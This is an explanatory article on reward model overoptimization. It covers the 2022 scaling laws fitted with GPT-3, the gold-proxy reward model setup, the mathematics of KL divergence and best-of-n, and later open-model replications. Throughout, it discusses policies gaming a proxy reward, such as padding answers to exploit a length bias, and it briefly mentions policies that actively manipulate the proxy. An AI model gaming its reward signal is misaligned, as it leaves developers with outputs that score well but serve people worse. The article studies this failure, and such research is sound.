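# Replications of reward model overoptimization scaling laws with open models

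## What is reward model overoptimization, and how is it measured?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in language model training in which the score from a reward model keeps rising while the quality of the text falls. A reward model is a second neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers often train a language model to write what people like by optimizing it against these predictions. Because the predictions are imperfect, raising the score improves the text only up to a point. Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

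Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization at OpenAI with closed GPT-3 models. They found that short formulas with two coefficients, α for the initial gain and β for the later decline, described the rise and fall well. Other groups have rerun parts of the study with open models, whose weights anyone can download, including Pythia, OPT, Gemma and Qwen3. Whether their results agree with the original depends a good deal on what each group measured.

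### Learning from human feedback

The training procedure has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the InstructGPT project), and the researchers train the language model to imitate those responses. The resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are the words it produces.

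In the second step people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which breaks down into pairs: nine responses give 36 comparisons. From these pairs they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula:

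P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it gives a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response. If the first response scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. These probabilities can also be accurate on new comparisons. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the probabilities from reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons closely matched how often people preferred each response, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

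Overoptimization can occur in the third step, which trains the policy to score highly on the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI observed it with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying how heavily each was optimized against the reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization, their preferences were negatively correlated with its predictions.

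This probably happens because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons over a narrow range of text, and hard optimization pushes the policy outside that range. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then produces answers well past the length that helps. The summarization reward models did tend to favor longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time.

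### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring a curve like this one with human judges is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training comparisons alone took thousands of labeler hours. Labelers also disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers picked the same response about 73% of the time, so a single judgement carries little information. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, which gives one point on one curve. A scaling law needs many points on many curves, because each reward model size and each amount of training data has its own curve.

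Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgments by replacing the people with a second reward model, called the gold reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which was trained on human comparisons in the usual way. Within the experiment, its scores count as the truth by definition.

1. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scores both. The response with the higher gold score gets the label "preferred".
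2. A proxy reward model, usually smaller than the gold one, trains on these labels. The original proxies ran from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. The researchers optimize the policy against the proxy alone.
4. At each stage of the optimization they score the policy's responses with both models.

The proxy learns to predict the gold model's preferences, roughly as an ordinary reward model learns to predict people's, but the gold model can judge any number of responses without human labelers. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. The full dataset of human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832.

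The labels are also cleaner than human ones because the response with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred, however small the difference. Some replications add "label noise" by deliberately flipping a share of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the setup cannot be used to detect any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

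Every optimized policy now has a proxy score and a gold score, and the proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score. Overoptimization, in the strict sense, occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. A widening gap alone doesn't meet this definition, because the gold score can still be rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. The later *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses a slightly broader definition that also includes cases where the gold score levels off.

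### KL divergence and d

The vertical axis of the curve is the gold score. The horizontal axis has to show how much optimization the policy has undergone, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt x, and researchers average the result over prompts. Each response from the optimized policy has a ratio, which is its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimized policy's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy gives a particular response one time in a thousand and the optimized policy always gives it,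 the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so for a policy trained by reinforcement learning the KL figure is an estimate from samples.

Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The choice also had empirical support, because the Anthropic study had found that reward rose roughly in a straight line against √KL, and Gao and colleagues found much the same pattern in their proxy scores at larger distances. On plots that use d, a policy twice as far away has four times the KL.

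### Best-of-n and PPO

There are two standard ways to push a policy towards a high proxy score. Best-of-n sampling is the simpler. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. No weights change. The number n sets the strength of the optimization, and its KL divergence has a well-known formula, which Stiennon and colleagues state in an appendix:

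KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks alone, so it doesn't depend on the language model or the proxy. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, set by its proxy score among the responses the reference policy would write. The rank of a single random sample is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of n samples is concentrated near 1, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n samples, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds the result close to the true divergence as long as n is small relative to the number of possible outputs.

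| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Because of the logarithm, the number of samples needed rises quickly with distance. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds about four nats. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n curves tend to stop at around 10 nats.

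Even within that range, the naive way of measuring is wasteful, because one estimate of best-of-1,000 uses 1,000 responses and an estimate of best-of-500 needs another 500. Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator that draws one pool of responses per prompt and reuses it for every n up to the size of the pool. They score the whole pool with both models and sort it by proxy score. For a given n, they take the response with the highest proxy score from each possible subset of n responses and average the gold scores. They don't have to go through the subsets one by one, because the sorted order determines how many subsets each response comes top in. With a pool of four and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top response has the higher proxy score in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6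 and 0.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but its precision varies with n. When n equals the size of the pool, there is only one subset, so the estimate uses a single winner per prompt. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their samples, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

The other method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, while keeping each new version close to the previous one. Many setups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

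One PPO run can produce a whole curve, since researchers can score the policy at successive points in training as its KL divergence grows. PPO can also reach a much higher KL than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues show sample summaries from a policy at a KL of 250, which no practical amount of best-of-n sampling could reach.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable because training leaves each model's zero point arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the reference policy's average is zero. Every curve then starts at zero, and its height is the gain over the reference policy.

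Gao and colleagues also rescale the scores. They divide the gold scores by their standard deviation. The proxy scores need a different correction because the training labels record only which response won. A response gets the same label whether the gold scores imply a 55% or a 99% chance that it is better, so a proxy trained on these labels gets the strength of preferences wrong. To correct this, Gao and colleagues multiply the proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the proxy's predicted probabilities fit the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out pairs. They do all of this rescaling after the experiments. It cannot affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, and they think it unlikely to matter for PPO, because PPO's optimizer is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

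The values of α and β depend on the units of the gold score, which makes them hard to compare across studies. If one group leaves its gold scores with a standard deviation of 2 and another rescales them to 1, the first group's α and β will be twice as large for the same behaviour. Scores from different gold models are in different units even after rescaling. A change of scale does not affect the value of d at which the gold score peaks, or whether a coefficient rises or falls as the proxy gets larger.

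### Two kinds of replication

A rerun can therefore agree with the original study in a weaker or a stronger sense. The weaker is a qualitative reproduction, in which the curves have the same shape as in the original, with the proxy score rising throughout while the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues give a small example in a footnote, which mentions "visually similar results" in WebGPT, a second OpenAI environment, but gives no coefficients. Such a result is evidence that overoptimization is not limited to one dataset, but it is very little evidence for the formulas, since many others also produce a curve that rises and then falls.

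A coefficient replication refits α and β and compares their trends with the original ones. This takes more work because researchers have to train a series of proxies that differ in one respect, such as parameter count, and put all the scores on one scale before fitting. They also have to optimize against each proxy until the gold score starts to fall, because β is hard to estimate from the rising part of a curve. Some studies only fit the original formula to new curves, without checking how the coefficients change. A good fit supports the formula's shape but doesn't show whether a larger proxy would lower β, as it did with GPT-3. Developers would need that trend to predict from small experiments how hard to optimize against a larger reward model.

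## What did the 2022 study fit, and how well was it supported?

Gao and colleagues found their trend with reward model size by optimizing one policy against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had trained for two passes over the human-written InstructGPT demonstrations. Each proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons that always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random, which gave noisier results. The main experiments ran PPO without a KL penalty. Others varied the amount of preference data, the policy size and the KL penalty.

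### The two formulas

Best-of-n and PPO needed different formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the optimized policy's average gold score minus the reference policy's average, and the logarithm is natural. The two methods have separate coefficients, whose values can differ between proxies.

Dividing both formulas by d gives the gold reward gained per unit of distance, which makes them easier to compare. This quantity falls by β each time d grows by one under best-of-n, and by about 0.69β each time d doubles under PPO. The PPO curve therefore bends more slowly, with a broader peak and a longer decline. With new data, one can plot R/d against d and against log d to see which plot is closer to a straight line.

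The two α's also mean different things. In the best-of-n formula, α is the curve's initial slope. In the PPO formula, log d is zero when d = 1, so α is the gold score at a KL of one nat. The slope of the PPO formula grows without limit as d approaches zero, which no real curve can do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and think the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin.

The 2022 study found both formulas by experiment and did not derive either. Later theory explains part of their shape. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than σ√(2K) over the reference policy, or about 1.41σ per unit of d. Best-of-n sampling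 roughly illustrates why the bound has this form. For large n, the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL.

This limit also shows that the PPO formula must fail at very small KL. The rescaled gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, so if they were normal, no policy could gain more than about 1.41 per unit of d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.35, the PPO formula exceeds that limit at any KL below about 0.1 nats. This error matters little when the peak is tens of nats away. The limit explains only the rise in gold score, not the later fall, so the β term still has no comparable derivation.

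The β values for PPO and best-of-n are not directly comparable, because PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n, sums this up as "not all nats are equal". When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score.

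### Where the gold score peaks

At the peak of each curve the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d* = α/(2β), with height R* = α²/(4β).

For PPO, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, and therefore

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R* = βd*.

Substituting log d* back into the formula gives a peak height of d*(α − α + β) = βd*. In both cases, the KL divergence at the peak is the square of d*.

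The coefficients in this table are invented, and they show how differently the two peaks respond to β:

| Method | α | β | d* | KL at peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 1.47 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

In the top row, the best-of-n peak is at about n = 1,400. Cutting β by 15% raises the KL at the best-of-n peak by 38%, while cutting it by 14% multiplies the KL at the PPO peak by 2.6. PPO is more sensitive because the formula for its peak KL has β inside an exponential. For small changes, each 1% cut in β raises the peak KL by about 2% for best-of-n and about 2α/β percent for PPO, which is nearly 6% when β = 0.35.

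This matters for predicting a stopping point. If the true β is 0.35, the true peak is at 41 nats, but an estimate of β that is 5% too high puts it at 31, and one that is 5% too low puts it at 55. Real peaks differ at least as much. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. In the PPO formula, fairly modest differences in α/β move the peak a long way. The peak is at 10 nats when the ratio is about 2.15, at 41 when it is 2.86, and at 106 when it is 3.33.

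The gold score is less sensitive than the location of the peak. If a developer trained to 106 nats when the true β was 0.35, the policy would score 1.89, 16% below the best it could have reached. The score would fall to the reference policy's level only at about 300 nats. Under the best-of-n formula, that point is at four times the KL of the peak, which in the top row would be 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt.

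Gao and colleagues plot the maximum best-of-n gold score they predict for each proxy size, but the caption gives the wrong formula for it, which could mislead someone repeating these calculations. The caption's formula, α/(2β), is the value of d at the peak, while the score there is α²/(4β). The units confirm this, since α is a score per unit of distance and β is a score per unit of distance squared, which makes α/β a distance. The same caption appears in the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. The mistake may affect only the caption, but the text gives no numbers to check this against.

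### How well did the formulas predict new data?

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying them on their own curves, so a good fit to those curves is weak evidence. Predicting new data is a better test, and the study includes one such test for best-of-n. The researchers settled on that formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit. They show the match in a plot but give no error figure.

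Extending the range from 6 to 10 nats can be enough to separate rival formulas. With suitable coefficients, the PPO formula matches the invented best-of-n curve (α = 1, β = 0.2) at n = 10 and n = 1,000, and stays within about 0.04 of it between those points. By n = 60,000, the best-of-n formula has fallen from its peak of 1.25 to 1.16, while the PPO formula is still rising, at 1.34. If the real coefficients were similar, the experiment was long enough to rule out a formula that fits the earlier data nearly as well.

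Gao and colleagues did not test the PPO formula in the same way. They fitted α and β to the low-KL part of each curve and checked whether the fitted formula matched the rest, but the ICML version states that they had already seen the complete curves when they chose the formula. Their check therefore shows that the coefficients can be estimated from early training, and is much weaker evidence that a logarithm is the right function.

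An appendix to the 2022 study describes other formulas tried for PPO. Ideally the formula would have a finite slope at the origin. The formula d(α − β log(1 + d)) does, but it extrapolated substantially worse, and replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would add a third coefficient. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a third coefficient, γ. With γ = 1, it is the best-of-n formula. When γ is small, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the power law becomes the logarithmic formula with different constants. The best fits to the PPO data had small values of γ, which put them near the logarithmic end of this family, where the penalty grows most slowly.

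That is some support for the logarithm, though similar formulas may fit other data about as well. For algorithms without a separate reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a quadratic in d had about the same error as the PPO formula.

The formulas also cover only the gold scores, because Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. With best-of-n, the proxy score is almost linear in d, but it curves slightly, and a linear fit worked badly. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave much smaller values of β, and these fits systematically underestimated the proxy scores when extended to higher KL. The study therefore gives no law for the gap between proxy and gold scores. This limits its use in ordinary training, where the developer has no gold model and sees only the proxy score.

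The formulas describe an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. In one of the study's examples, more optimization lowers the gold score and then raises it again. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters. At n = 10 the winning answer is a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 the winner is an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 an answer about potholes wins with a gold score of 0.55, the highest in the example.

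### How do the coefficients change with proxy size?

For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically with the number of proxy parameters, so making the proxy ten times larger changed each coefficient by roughly the same amount, whether the proxy started at 3 million parameters or 300 million. For PPO, α hardly depended on proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could use a single value for every proxy and let β account for all the differences between them, which gave a clean curve. With both methods, β decreased as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall.

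Because α is the PPO formula's score at d = 1, holding it constant forces all the fitted curves to cross at that point. Below d = 1, where log d is negative, the formula gives higher gold scores to the policies trained against smaller proxies. There is no obvious reason why a worse reward model should help early in training, so this is probably another result of the formula's problems near the origin. A constant α is best understood as a convenient simplification that works over the rest of the curve.

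The logarithmic trend would also be risky to extend far beyond the study's proxies, which cover three tenfold increases in size. Suppose, for illustration, that α stays at 1 while β starts at 0.35 and falls by 0.05 with every tenfold increase. The KL at the PPO peak then rises from 41 nats to 106, then to about 400, and then to about 3,000. After seven tenfold increases, β reaches zero and the formula no longer has a peak. Either the trend bends before that point or sufficiently large reward models are immune to overoptimization, and the study has no evidence of such immunity.

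Both ends of that range call for some caution. At the small end, Gao and colleagues trained two more reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they didn't follow the trend. Excluding them was reasonable, since a reward model that has learned almost nothing gives the policy little to optimize, but it means the smooth trend applies only to reward models that have learned the task to some degree.

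The biggest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues added a warning that their setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Similar models of similar size may well make similar mistakes. If they do, a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, which looks like an improvement. Some of the fall in β could therefore come from larger proxies becoming more like the gold model, including its faults. An experiment with a much larger gold model, or one from a different family, would help separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

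### Two kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues proposed interpreting the coefficients using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. They connected α with "regressional" Goodhart, which comes from noise in the proxy, and β with "extremal" Goodhart, which comes from pushing the policy outside the range of text the proxy was trained on.

Regressional Goodhart is easiest to see when the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. A response with a very high proxy score usually got there partly through quality and partly through luck. If both X and Z are normal with a mean of zero, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

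E[X | X + Z = x̂] = x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the noise varies as much as the quality, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 1. The proxy overstates the improvement, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. Because proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues suggest measuring regressional Goodhart by subtracting α from the slope of the proxy score.

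Noise of this sort can't make the gold score fall. The researchers expected the fall to come mainly from extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, the decrease in β with proxy size means that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar text. The taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. The researchers thought this would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. The last category, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that the scaling laws might break down for policies that can.

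There are good reasons to treat the interpretation as tentative. For PPO, the split between the two terms depends partly on the unit of measurement. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would multiply every d by 1.2 and change where on the curve the logarithm is zero. Part of the β term would then move into the α term, even though the policies and their scores were the same. The amount of noise in a reward model presumably doesn't depend on the choice of unit. A reader of the study also objected online that Goodhart effects needn't separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that some regressional Goodhart can be cleanly separated, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

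A fall in the gold score also doesn't require extremal Goodhart, since the argument above assumes normal noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) generalized the result and showed that it depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), selecting for a higher proxy score can raise the gold score without limit. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected gold score eventually returns to its starting value.

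The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. Under a normal distribution, values become much rarer with each step into the tail, so a very high proxy score most likely comes from a combination of high quality and large error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, a huge error is not much rarer than a large one. As the threshold for the proxy score rises, the responses that pass it increasingly have enormous errors and ordinary quality. The gold score rises under light selection and then falls back, much as it does in the overoptimization curves. Gao and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that the fall must come either from noise that breaks their assumptions or from another kind of Goodhart effect.

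The size of the fall in gold score and the distribution of reward model scores could both help decide between these explanations. Independent errors can bring the gold score back to the reference policy's level but not below it, whereas both fitted formulas keep falling forever. A policy that ends up clearly worse than the reference policy therefore points to something beyond independent noise. To examine the distribution, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

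These results are evidence against heavy-tailed noise as the usual cause of overoptimization, so they give the extremal explanation some indirect support. That support is limited because the distribution of scores is only a rough guide to the distribution of errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues kept the interpretation of α but dropped the passage that attributed β to extremal Goodhart.

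### One environment and no table of coefficients

All the fits come from the InstructGPT setting. Gao and colleagues wrote that their results were valuable mainly if they reflected general phenomena, and they listed tests in other environments first among future work. They also left most PPO settings at their defaults and cautioned that other settings might produce different trends. A replication that changes the models usually changes the prompts and PPO settings too, so a trend that differs from the original isn't necessarily due to the models.

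Exact comparison with the study is also difficult because it shows the fitted coefficients only in plots. Readers must estimate β for a particular proxy from a graph, and for PPO, an error of a few percent in β moves the predicted peak by several times that percentage.

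## Does gold reward still rise and then fall with open models?

Gold reward often still rises and then falls with open models, although the rise has been easier to reproduce than the fall. In the first open replication, the fall under best-of-n sampling was hard to see until the researchers deliberately added errors to the training labels. Later studies that optimized against a single reward model have found a fall, a plateau or a steady rise, and some of the disagreement is probably due to how far each study optimized its policy.

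### The first open rerun

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether combining several proxies reduces overoptimization. They needed single proxies as a baseline, so they rebuilt the 2022 experiment from open components. The policy and proxies came from Pythia, a suite of open language models in many sizes. AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating training on human feedback, supplied the prompts and the gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

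The researchers first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations, then followed the original procedure to create comparisons for 46,000 instructions. They turned each language model into a proxy by replacing the layer that converts its internal state into words with one that outputs a single score. This shrank Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters to proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They trained each proxy for five passes over the comparisons.

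| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-3, 1.2B | Pythia, 1.4B |
| Proxies | GPT-3, 3M to 3B | Pythia, 7M, 44M and 1.3B |
| Gold model | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 | 46,000 |
| Label noise | None | None, 25% or 35% (25% in the best-of-n reproduction) |
| Largest n | 60,000 | 12,500 |
| PPO | No KL penalty in the main runs | 3,000 steps, with and without a KL penalty |
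| Seeds | Not stated for the main curves | Five for best-of-n, three for PPO |
| Fitted α and β | Yes | No |

The open setup improves on the original in its choice of gold model, which is more than five times the size of the largest proxy and comes from outside the Pythia suite. The original gold model was only twice the size of the largest proxy and belonged to the same family. The open proxy and gold models are therefore less likely to share errors that would hide overoptimization.

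In an appendix, Coste and colleagues compare their results with the original ones. They plot best-of-n gold scores for proxies of several sizes, and for 44-million-parameter proxies trained on different amounts of data. In both plots, the gold scores follow a trend similar to the original. A third plot shows PPO runs against 44-million-parameter proxies, again with varying amounts of data, and overoptimization gets worse as the runs go on. They call this a "qualitative reproduction", which is accurate because they report no fitted α or β.

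The study's sample answers show what overoptimization looks like. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then filled a long paragraph by repeating that it was a major hub and a popular destination. Best-of-n against a single proxy gave a short answer that digressed to a direct flight from San Francisco. The researchers suspect that the PPO runs exploited a reward for length regardless of content, the example Gao and colleagues used to explain overoptimization.

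### Errors in the training labels

The largest departure from the original is the label noise. For the best-of-n curves in the appendix, Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to "highlight overoptimization", which they had found difficult to observe within their limited range of n. AlpacaFarm's developers had reported a similar effect of noise. The original curves fell with clean labels, so this part of the rerun reproduces the result only under different conditions.

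Label noise seems necessary for overoptimization only with best-of-n. The caption of the PPO plot doesn't give a noise level, but the study reports that ensembles reduced overoptimization under PPO both with and without noise, so single proxy reward models must have overoptimized with clean labels too.

The researchers also added noise to imitate human annotators, who typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. However, a 25% error rate is fairly harsh. If two labelers each make independent errors on 25% of comparisons, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The 73% agreement in the InstructGPT project would correspond to an error rate of only about 16%. People also probably disagree most about responses of similar quality, whereas these artificial errors affect easy and difficult comparisons alike.

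Random errors don't change which response the labels favor on average, because the better response still wins three times out of four. With unlimited data, a proxy could therefore learn the same ranking as it would from clean labels, but a limited dataset now gives it less information. A clean label on an evenly balanced comparison carries one bit, and a label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.19 bits. By that measure, 46,000 noisy comparisons hold about as much information as 8,700 clean ones. This is only a rough guide to how well a neural network learns, but it suggests that noise acts partly like a smaller dataset. Training for five passes may add to the harm, since the proxy sees each wrong label repeatedly and can memorize it.

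### How a fall can stay out of sight

The best-of-n formula helps explain why the researchers had trouble seeing a fall. The gold score peaks at d* = α/(2β), so an experiment that stops at a distance d_max reaches the peak only if

β/α > 1/(2·d_max).

At n = 12,500, the KL divergence is 8.4 nats and d_max is 2.90, so β/α must exceed 0.17. At n = 60,000, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the threshold is 0.16.

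Reaching the peak is not enough, because the curve is flat there. Subtracting the formula from its own maximum gives the share of the peak score that has been lost at any later distance:

fall from peak = (d/d* − 1)².

The loss grows with the square of the overshoot, so it is small at first. A policy whose d is 10% past the peak loses 1% of its peak score, and one whose d is 20% past it loses 4%. The table shows this calculation for several values of n.

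| Largest n | KL (nats) | β/α needed to reach the peak | β/α needed for a 10% fall | Fall if β/α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | None, still rising |
| 405 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.29 | None, still rising |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 2% |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 3% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 7% |

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gold score is 1.25 and a 3% fall is about 0.03. If the winning responses' gold scores have a standard deviation of about 1, their average over the 1,000 test prompts Coste and colleagues used has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the fall. Comparing the same prompts before and after the peak removes some of that error, but random differences between proxies add to it.

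Generating and scoring 12,500 responses for each of the 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Going to 60,000 would take nearly five times as long and extend the range by only 1.6 nats. In the same invented example, a 10% fall would require about 140,000 responses per prompt.

The formula also suggests that noise could have made the fall visible either by raising β, so that the penalty for distance grows faster, or by lowering α, so that there is less initial gain for the penalty to overcome. With β = 0.15 and α = 1, the peak is at 11 nats, beyond the open experiment's range. If noise lowers α to 0.7 and β stays the same, the peak moves to 5.4 nats and the gold score falls 6% from its peak by the end of the range. A more visible fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger β, and only fitted coefficients could separate the two effects.

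Averaging over proxies can hide a fall as well. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data with different random seeds. With clean labels, the proxy with the highest validation loss (the worst fit to held-out comparisons) did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The best-of-n formula is linear in α and β, so the average of several curves follows the same formula with averaged coefficients. If three proxies have β = 0.2 and two have β = 0.1, all with α = 1, the first three peak at 6.25 nats, but the average curve peaks at 9.8 nats and would still be rising at n = 12,500.

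The odd result for validation loss also does not fit well with the 2022 study's hypothesis that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for that hypothesis. Five proxies are too few to refute it, but they suggest that validation loss is a poor predictor of which of several similar proxies will fail.

### Later reruns with one reward model

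Later groups reused the procedure with different models, prompts and gold models. Most were testing a new way to train reward models and included an ordinary proxy for comparison. Their results are useful evidence, but these groups had more reason to choose settings where the ordinary proxy fails than to look for ones where it doesn't.

The clearest fall without added noise comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their method keeps a reward model's ability to generate text while it learns to score responses. They compared it with ordinary proxies built on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, using 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled up to n = 405, or 5 nats. For some of the ordinary methods, gold scores leveled off or fell after about 4 nats while proxy scores kept rising.

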